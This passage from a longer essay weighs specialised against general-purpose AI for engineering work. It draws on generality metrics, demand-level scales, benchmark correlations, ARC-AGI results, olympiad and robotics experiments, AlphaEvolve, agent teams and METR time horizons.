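Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also argue that limited resources favour generality. Easy tasks take fewer resources to solve, so an agent with a small brain or little computing power succeeds most often if it handles the easy tasks of every kind first. Goldfeder and colleagues also reasoned from limited resources, but they recommended specialists. The argument for generality assumes that all tasks are equally likely and equally rewarded. It is weaker when a few difficult tasks matter far more than the rest, as they may in an animal's habitat.

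### From mazes to flowers

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, other animals and AI systems. These are some of their results:

| Test | Subjects | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted images | People, macaques, neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
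| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Chess tournament, 2005 | 12 programs | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Classifying iris flowers | 419 programs | 0.84 | 0.11 |

In the maze test, people had to find a route that collected as many dots as possible. About one person in eight had a generality below 0, which means they did worse on the easier mazes. No single statistical factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation between people, so the group showed no dominant general factor, although some individuals were very general.

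The clearest examples of capable specialists are two programs built around arithmetic progressions and tested on letter series. The researchers calculated each series' difficulty with the formula based on Levin's search method. The programs reached a capability of between 11 and 12. They solved some difficult series based on progressions but failed on simple series that followed other patterns, so their generality was lower than most people's.

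The rats had to distinguish a new odour from up to 72 earlier ones. The number of odours had so little effect on their success that it did not predict which trials a rat would get right. In the image test, people scored higher than macaques and six neural networks in both capability and generality. The high correlation between these two measures may have arisen because the experiment covered only a small range of difficulties.

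Charles Spearman, who proposed a general factor in human intelligence, suspected that the factor is weaker among more able people. Of the 13 analyses in the paper, only one, a second analysis of the flower programs, shows a marked decline in generality as capability rises. The paper therefore offers little evidence that a system must become more specialised to become more capable.

But the flower programs also show that the word "general" means little without a specified set of tasks. Each program only assigns an iris to one of three species from four measurements, which is about as narrow as AI can be, yet their average generality is far higher than that of people in mazes. The metric measures how evenly an agent succeeds within a test, so a narrow system can score perfectly on its own small set of tasks. The metric would be informative about engineering only if the test covered a fair sample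 of engineering work and assigned a difficulty to each item. For the chess programs and orangutans, the researchers had to derive difficulty from the subjects' own results, which makes it more likely that success will fall as difficulty rises.

### Scales for what a task demands

A single difficulty scale can't show why a task is hard, so Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate each task on 18 scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; final version in *Nature*, 2026). Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person takes to answer it.

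Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. The knowledge levels correspond roughly to stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study. On every scale, the researchers intended each further level to cut the share of people who could answer by a factor of about ten, but they haven't yet calibrated the scales against real populations. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and called the result ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Five members of the team also rated 900 questions, and their agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is considered good.

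The team then tested 15 language models, the most capable of which was OpenAI's o1. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, they plotted its success rate at each level of that demand. At each level, they used only questions whose other demands were no higher, so that they were less likely to mistake a failure in arithmetic for ignorance of chemistry. They fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to the points and took the area under it as the model's ability, which is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

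Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an estimated ability of 4.3 in natural science. It answered 62% of the questions used for this estimate correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if the level-5 questions were repeated 500 times, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its ability would remain 4.3. In this sense, the method measures ability separately from performance on a particular test, because the estimate doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains.

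The profiles can also explain odd patterns in benchmark scores. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 has ability levels between 4.2 and 4.5 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It scores 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematical problems with much lower demands, and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. It does slightly worse on GPQA than on the easy version of OlymMATH. GPQA requires less reasoning, but it also requires a lot of scientific knowledge, and strength in one ability doesn't make up for a lack of another.

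### Predicting success on new tasks

To test whether demands predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each model, using the demands of each question and how easily one could guess the answer. They compared it with a predictor that used numerical summaries of the question's words, and with a language model trained on the full text. The measure of accuracy is the chance that the predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models:

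| Basis of the prediction | New questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The demand levels lose the least predictive power on unfamiliar material, which is good evidence that they capture something general about the tasks. For o1, however, the figure on new benchmarks is only 0.71, which the team attributes partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models. On new benchmarks, the predicted probabilities differ from actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average. That may be accurate enough for choosing between two chatbots, but the error is several times larger than a tolerance of 0.01 allows.

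This evidence includes very little engineering. The scale for applied science covers engineering along with medicine, law and agriculture, but none of the 20 benchmarks is specific to engineering. MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, may contain some engineering exam questions. The selection rules also exclude tasks with long answers or several valid ones. That excludes almost all design work, since there are many acceptable ways to build a bridge. The benchmarks don't cover robotics, and they contain few tasks in which a system has to act and adapt.

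Researchers could extend the scales to engineering, as Zhou and colleagues invite them to do. But rating a task's demands requires a description of the task, and a rating for the flooded cellar would be nearly useless until someone had found where the water came from.

Small errors also accumulate over the many steps of a long project, so a system may have every ability the project needs and still fail to finish it. Zhou and colleagues warn that a test made of many easy parts underestimates ability for the same reason.

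### Why benchmark scores rise together

Another way to look for general ability is to check whether systems that do well on one test also do well on others. Spearman found this pattern in people and explained it with a common factor he called *g*. Krakauer (2026) emphasises in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general intelligence in this tradition refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities someone has.

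Language models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. The first component accounts for about half of the variation, and all its large weights are positive. CadEval, a test of computer-aided design, has a weight of 0.24, close to those of the mathematics and science tests. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not much below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category.

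The correlation among these scores does not show that one underlying ability drives them, because a collection of narrow systems like Drexler's could produce the same common factor as a single general mind. Suppose a company trained a separate specialist for every benchmark and put all of them behind one chat window. A competitor that did the same with twice the budget would do better on every test, and so would next year's version of each product. Scores on different tests would then be highly correlated across products, even though the specialists had nothing in common.

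Epoch AI calls these two possibilities the "deep" and the "contingent" world, and thinks benchmark scores fit both about equally well. It finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a weak second component of the scores. Models that score high on this component work well as agents but are relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and the improvement apparently didn't fully carry over to mathematics.

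Comparing models released years apart also inflates the correlations between their scores on different tasks, because, as Epoch AI notes, such models differ on almost any task. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among schoolchildren of all ages because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but this doesn't show that both depend on a common ability.

The number of factors isn't stable either. The ADeLe Team point out that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one. Factors describe a population of models that changes every few months, and adding many copies of one unusual model could alter the result. The scores are also noisy. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports this from an analysis of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard.

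Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the general component still predicts their scores. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

François Chollet makes the same objection to measuring intelligence by skill in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, where he argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If two apprentices started with the same knowledge and now weld equally well, the one who needed ten practice joints is more intelligent by this definition than the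 one who needed a thousand.

Chollet built a test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, on this principle. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. Since every puzzle has its own rule, memorising answers to old ones shouldn't help.

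A specialised system can nevertheless do quite well on ARC-AGI-1. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters, the numbers it learns in training. It scored 45%, more than most large language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters. According to a follow-up paper, *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), the model keeps two sets of numbers as working memory. It revises the first set several times with the puzzle as input, uses the result to revise the second, and repeats the cycle.

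This network is narrow AI. It works on grid puzzles and can't read a sentence, yet it beat general-purpose systems on a test meant to measure progress towards general intelligence. But it scored only 8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. Purpose-built systems did better on that test in the 2025 contest run by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests. The best of 15,154 entries solved 24% of the private puzzles, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle.

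### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve all of the games. It also reports two very different scores, from September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model:

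| Harness | What the model keeps between turns | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to write | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, condensed when it becomes long | 99.9% |

A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

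A low score on such a test therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks general ability, because the model may only have lost track of what it had worked out. The test measures the model together with its harness, which is also how an engineer would use it. The standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies, because it is the same for all of them.

Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect.

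In another setup, Astra could run its own code and wrote tools specific to each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Drexler's development services are supposed to build narrow tools in a similar way, but here one model did all the work.

These results make it hard to argue that any particular test requires generality. Once a test's format is known, somebody can try to build a specialist for its family of puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model is one such specialist, though only a partly successful one. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents memorisation but doesn't hide the format. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes purpose-built contest entries from general-purpose models, which is sensible because the same score is evidence of different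 things for each.

A high score is stronger evidence when it comes from a general-purpose model, since the same model also does many other kinds of work. But counting actions measures only the experience a player gains within a game. Chollet's definition also requires counting any similar games in the model's training data, which the score does not account for. The human players had a lifetime of experience too, so an exact comparison may be impossible.

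ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and doesn't claim that Astra has reached it. It notes that the games have fixed goals and deterministic rules, unlike the real world. In a deterministic game, a player who presses a button once and sees a door open learns what the button does. An engineer who opens a valve once learns much less, because a valve that sticks once in a thousand times will usually open on the first try.

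## Experiments: specialised against general-purpose systems on the same tasks

Measures of general ability only indirectly indicate how well a system will do a particular job. A more direct test is to give a specialised and a general-purpose system the same job and compare the results. Researchers have done this mostly where results are easy to score, as in programming contests.

### Programming contests

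At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students write programs to solve six problems, each worth up to 100 points and divided into subtasks that earn part of the total. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI entered a specialised system called o1-ioi in 2024 and described it in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The developers trained o1, a general-purpose model, further on programming and designed a strategy for the contest. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, ran them on test inputs it had generated, and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted programs from the best ones.

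OpenAI later tested o3, a newer general-purpose model, without this strategy. The table gives ratings on Codeforces, a website that rates programmers in much the same way as chess players:

| System | Rating | Share of competitors it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi (o1 with further training on programming) | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96% |
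| o1-ioi with the full contest strategy | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

The results on the 2024 olympiad problems were similar. With 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it near the middle of the field. o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI had o3 write only about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation.

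The first four rows of the table favour specialisation. All four start from the same model, and specialisation raised its rating by 541 points. The last row is for a different model, o3, which OpenAI had given much more training. The version of o3 that attempted the olympiad problems also had more recent training data. The comparison doesn't include o3 with the contest strategy, so we can't tell whether specialisation would have helped o3 as well, but it does show that a better general-purpose model can make a hand-built strategy unnecessary. On problems where answers were hard to check, o3 often wrote a slow, simple program and compared its answers with those of its faster one, a check that nobody had designed for it.

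Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, specialised two of NVIDIA's general-purpose models and compared them with other companies' models. These are some of the scores on the 2025 olympiad when a model has one attempt at each problem:

| Model | Specialised for contests | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | no | 21.7% |
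| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | yes | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | no | 45.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | yes | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | no | 55.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | no | 66.0% |

Nano uses 3 billion parameters at a time and Ultra uses 55 billion, so specialisation lifted a small model above a general-purpose model about 18 times its size. A company that wants cheap contest programs should therefore specialise. But the best general-purpose model still outperformed both specialists, which had trained on worked solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another general-purpose model. When the researchers trained Ultra on GLM-5.2's solutions instead, its score rose to 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's own score.

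The team then ran a specialised version of Ultra during the 2026 olympiad, unofficially and without supervision by the organisers. In each round, the system wrote hundreds of programs per problem, submitted ten, and used their scores to improve the next batch. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The researchers had adapted their usual procedure for this run, for example by generating 1,000 candidates in the last round. Five later runs with the usual procedure averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the adaptations may have made no difference. It is unknown whether GLM-5.2 would have scored higher with the same procedure.

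Feedback from the judges raised Nano's score about as much as specialised training did. On the 2025 problems, training raised it from 130 points to 291, and five rounds of submission and correction then raised it to 468. Outside simulation, engineers can rarely test many versions of a structure such as a bridge, see which ones fail, and try again.

### Olympiad mathematics

In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof was trained on millions of problems and wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry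 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof took up to three days on some of its problems, whereas students have two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general-purpose model with extra time to reason, had solved five of the six new problems within the students' time limit, scoring 35 points.

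The seven-point difference amounts to a single problem, and the two years had different problems, so the scores alone prove little. Deep Think was also newer and had some special preparation. TechBriefly (2025) reports that its developers gave it a selection of good solutions to mathematical problems and general tips on olympiad questions.

A more informative difference is how much help the systems needed from people. In 2024, experts had to translate each problem into formal language before the specialised systems could start, whereas Deep Think read the original wording. Engineering also requires someone to turn a client's description into a specification, and a specialised system that starts from the finished specification leaves that work to others.

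Specialised systems have an advantage where errors have serious consequences. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof is correct as long as the problem was translated faithfully, but human graders had to read Deep Think's arguments to check whether they were sound. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) notes that recent AI systems typically lack the formal verification that would guarantee correctness. An organisation could combine the advantages of both by having a general-purpose model write proofs in Lean and a narrow program check them. The translation would then be the weak point, because an error there could lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

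### Robots that learned one task or hundreds

In programming and mathematics, the general-purpose systems were also newer, which makes the effect of generality hard to isolate. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute avoided much of this difficulty by training both kinds of policy itself. The robots learned by imitation, mostly from demonstrations in which a person steered the arms through a task.

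Each single-task policy learned one task from scratch. The multitask policy learned from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, drawn from public data and more than 500 of the institute's own tasks. The team also finetuned the multitask policy, which means training it further on one task at a time. Each finetuned policy and its single-task counterpart learned from the same demonstrations of that task.

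The researchers ran 1,800 trials on real robots, usually 50 for each combination of task, policy and conditions. In simulation, they ran 200 per combination. The evaluators tested the policies in random order, without knowing which one was running. To give each policy the same start, they laid a picture of the desired scene over the camera image and moved the objects until the two matched.

Without finetuning, the multitask policy was no better overall than the single-task policies, even on tasks it had been trained on, and it was worse on real robots under ordinary conditions. The team later found an error in how it had prepared the training data, which may have contributed. The finetuned policies did better overall than the single-task ones. In simulation, they were clearly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under ordinary conditions, and on 10 of 16 when the researchers changed the conditions.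 Broad training therefore helped most when conditions differed from the demonstrations, which is direct evidence that it helps with unpredictability. However, the changes were fairly modest, and the researchers had chosen them in advance.

Broad training also reduced the number of new demonstrations a robot needed. On five new and complicated tasks in simulation, a finetuned policy needed less than 30% as many demonstrations as a policy trained from scratch to perform equally well. When a real robot had to set a breakfast table, a policy finetuned on 15% of the demonstrations beat a single-task policy that was trained on all of them but never finished setting the table.

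Some strange failures don't show up in the averages. When one finetuned policy had to turn a cup upside down in simulation, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 trials. The single-task policy did substantially better on this task.

Fifty trials are also far too few to establish that a policy is reliable enough for demanding work. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, its observed rate in 50 trials will usually fall between about 36% and 64%. The team deliberately made the tasks difficult, aiming for success rates near 50%, so that differences between policies would be easier to see. The experiment can rank training methods, but it can't show that any of the resulting policies could safely operate an airlock unsupervised.

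The best policies in this experiment were made by finetuning a multitask policy on a single task. Each finetuned policy did only that task, so it was narrow AI by the usual definition, but its advantage came from training on hundreds of other tasks. An argument about narrow and general systems therefore has to distinguish what a system learned from and what it does. The robots also needed a person to demonstrate every new task, and these demonstrations would be unnecessary only if the multitask policy could do new tasks without finetuning.

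### Proteins, weather and chips

Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting are popular examples of successful specialisation. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures far better than other programs designed for the task. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast made better ten-day weather forecasts on most measures than a leading conventional system, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. Neither result compares a specialised system with a general-purpose one. That comparison is also becoming harder to define, because a general-purpose model with access to AlphaFold can run it.

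Chip design is a more contentious example. Designers have to place a chip's large blocks, called macros, so that the finished chip is fast, compact and power-efficient. Google's AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time, learning from experience which layouts score well. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip's low sample efficiency, meaning it needs a great many attempts to learn.

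Researchers have disputed AlphaChip's results for years. For a later revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), independent researchers trained AlphaChip from scratch and also finetuned the version Google released in August 2024. They compared both with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and at first accepts some harmful changes to avoid getting stuck. On a design with 532 macros, simulated annealing produced shorter wiring and a better overall score, using a fraction of the time and computing resources.

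*That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a defence of AlphaChip, rejects this kind of scepticism as unfounded. The critics' assessment quotes the reply that engineers have used AlphaChip in production on blocks with over 500 macros. Both sides could be right, since a tool can be good enough for real chips and still perform worse than a method that uses fewer resources.

Both programs only place macros, so the dispute isn't about narrow versus general AI. But simulated annealing is a general technique that works on almost any problem where one can score a candidate solution and change it slightly. People have also used it for timetables and delivery routes. Here it did better than a method developed and trained for chips, so a special-purpose method isn't necessarily the best one, even for a fixed task.

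The dispute also shows how hard it is to score engineering. Placement programs optimise a quick substitute score because measuring a layout's actual quality takes much longer, so the program with the better score may still produce the worse chip. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* lists other influences on quality, including power delivery and whether there is room for all the wires.

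### General-purpose proposals and narrow tests

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the two kinds of system. Suppose an engineer wants a better rule for assigning jobs to the machines in a data centre. She writes a description of the problem, a simple working rule, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores any proposed rule, perhaps by replaying last month's jobs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the process that follows as an imitation of natural selection. A language model receives some of the best rules so far, in code, and writes altered versions. The evaluator runs and scores them, the system stores the results, and the better rules become the starting point for the next round.

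According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system uses a fast model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ones. That announcement and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, report these engineering results among others:

| Task | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average |
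| Dividing up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini | 23% faster, which cuts Gemini's training time by 1% |
| Finding workable settings for a power grid | Success rate rose from 14% to over 88% |
| Deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory | Two days of work instead of months |
| Planning routes for a logistics company | 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 km a year |

These are the company's own figures, but *CodeEvolve* (2025) provides some outside support for the method. It describes an open-source system of the same type that matches or exceeds AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

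Judging by the figures, each task is also a small part of a project. Making one operation 23% faster saved only 1% of the training time, so that operation took up about a twentieth of the total. People had already decided what the operation was for and where it fit in the larger system before AlphaEvolve improved it.

In the power-grid example, the task is to decide how much each power station should generate to meet demand cheaply without overloading the lines. Google had trained a neural network for this, and AlphaEvolve improved it. A general-purpose model thus helped to build the specialised system that performs the task. That system still finds no workable solution in up to 12% of cases, and operators then need slower methods.

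AlphaEvolve also did better than AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system that specialised in finding ways to multiply matrices. A method from 1969, applied twice, multiplies two four-by-four matrices using 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers, while AlphaTensor had improved on the old method for this size only in binary arithmetic. AlphaEvolve used stronger models, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between o1-ioi and o3. It got its result by designing a narrow program that searches for such methods.

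This arrangement suits tasks with a low tolerance for failure, because the language model can be wrong most of the time without doing harm, as long as the evaluator rejects its mistakes. When AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's chips, the new circuit had to pass checks that it still gave correct results. The job-assignment rule is ordinary code that engineers can read, predict and repair. General ability is necessary only while people can still inspect the design, and the system that goes into service is narrow. But a system far from any engineer would also have to write the evaluator, and a bad evaluator would accept bad designs.

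### Teams of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when it helps to divide work among several AI agents. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and the system merged their answers at the end. In the others, the agents discussed the problem, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The experiments used nine language models from three companies on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations, with the same tools, instructions and total computing budget for teams and single agents. These are the average scores on five of the six:

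| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

Financial analysis divides easily into parts that can be done at the same time. One agent could study the news about a merger while another read the companies' filings and a third looked at their operations, and the coordinator then combined the findings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the previous one. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the supplies and one to craft, although only the third was necessary. The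 messages between them used up computing budget that a single agent could use for the task.

Engineering projects include some tasks that can be done in parallel and others that must be done in sequence. Different teams can calculate the wind load on a bridge and survey the riverbed at the same time, but the piers must be standing before anyone pours the deck. These results suggest dividing parallel tasks among several agents and leaving sequential ones to a single agent.

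Software repair is the closest of these tasks to engineering, and every kind of team did 2% to 15% worse on it than a single agent. Each combination of model and team attempted only 20 problems, so the smaller losses may be due to chance. Kim and colleagues attribute the result to the single agents' already good scores. They found that using a team tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that holds for later models, dividing the work among agents will help less as individual models improve.

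Teams also spread mistakes. By a measure based on the extra computation that coordination failures cause, separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times and agents with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures overstate the harm, because the teams' final error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents. A coordinator that checks the work still limits the damage.

Kim and colleagues' statistical model uses measurable features of the team and the task to pick the best arrangement, and it was right in 87% of held-out cases. It explains only 37% of the variation in scores, so it is much better at choosing between arrangements than at predicting how well any of them will do.

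All the agents in this study run on general-purpose language models, so the experiment tests the division of work, not specialisation. A team of Drexler's narrow services might do better, because each member would be an expert, or worse, because none could step in when the plan failed. The fixed budget also puts teams at a disadvantage. A firm that hires three engineers normally pays three salaries, and it may accept the extra cost to finish a project sooner.

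Another option is to give a single agent a library of specialised skills. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that such an agent can perform nearly as well as a team of agents, with much less computation and delay. Once the library passes a certain size, however, the agent becomes worse at choosing the right skill. This happens mainly because some skills resemble each other, and the number of skills alone doesn't explain it. Sending the oxygen pipe to the nitrogen specialist is the same problem. Grouping the skills, so that the agent chooses a group and then a skill within it, reduces the confusion.

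### Work that comes before the score

Every experiment described here began after somebody had decided what would count as success. That decision can take longer than the search for a solution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper about how experts use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that the experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and the scoring that would guide it to valid solutions. They worked out many details of what they wanted only after seeing the first results. Google DeepMind, by contrast, set up most of its trials on more than 50 open mathematical problems within hours. Mathematicians had probably already done most of the work of defining success when they stated those problems precisely.

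The flooded cellar has no such statement. Once the owner has worked out a score that includes the foundations, the neighbour's drainage and the cost of electricity, the task is largely bounded, and a specialised system may well be the best choice for the rest. Comparisons on tasks that already have a score therefore leave out the work of devising one, which is the part of the job that seems to need general ability most.

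Resources are rarely equal either. Ficek and colleagues, whose system ran on up to 760 processors, say that their olympiad result compares whole systems under the same time limits, not with equal resources. For robots, it is unclear what equal resources would mean. The finetuned policies used the same demonstrations of each task as the policies they were compared with, plus 1,700 hours of other demonstrations. That extra training is wasteful if a factory needs a robot for one task, but it adds little per task if it serves 500.

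An experiment closer to Hein and Baxter's question would fix both systems and their budgets before anyone chose the project, then give each system only the client's complaint. The 2026 programming olympiad partly met these conditions, because the developers could not see the problems in advance. But they knew that there would be six problems, that each would have a correct answer, and that a judge would score every attempt within minutes.

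## Tests: AI agents on long engineering tasks

An olympiad problem takes a student an hour or two, while an engineering job can take a professional weeks. Several research groups now test general-purpose AI agents on longer tasks, from a day of programming to a whole architectural commission. They didn't test specialised systems for comparison, so their results don't show whether a set of narrow systems would get further than one general-purpose system.

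### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the right kind of file from a list of four, takes a person three seconds. A much longer one, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours. METR (2026) later expanded the collection to 228 tasks.

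Skilled professionals first attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length, t. An agent then attempts the same task several times without help, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length t at which p is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025.

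The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The hours also reflect how long a newcomer would take, since the people METR timed had no previous experience of the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as its maintainers did. If that ratio holds elsewhere, a 16-hour task might take a maintainer about one to three hours.

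### The price of a stricter success rate

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart. The model's time horizon is at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, less than a fifth as long. Earlier models had a similar gap between the two.

Few engineers would accept a failure rate of 20%, so it is worth asking what the curve implies at higher success rates. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the two published values give a β of about 0.84. One can also assume that the agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, which gives it a half-life like that of a radioactive atom. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined METR's data with this model in mind. The table extends both curves:

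| Required success rate | Longest task on METR's type of curve | Longest task with a 16-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 95% | 29 minutes | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 16 seconds | 1 minute 23 seconds |

The rows below the 80% row are extrapolations, and METR doesn't report horizons at 99%. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The choice of curve changes the estimates in the last two rows by a factor of three to five. But both curves imply that an agent that can often do two days' work unaided may be dependable only for minutes of work at a time, and errors compound when a project consists of many such tasks.

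The 16-hour figure is uncertain. METR warns that measurements above this length are unreliable with its current tasks. The longest of these tasks take people about 30 hours, so there is little room above 16 hours to see where a strong model starts to fail, and a few results can change the estimate a lot.

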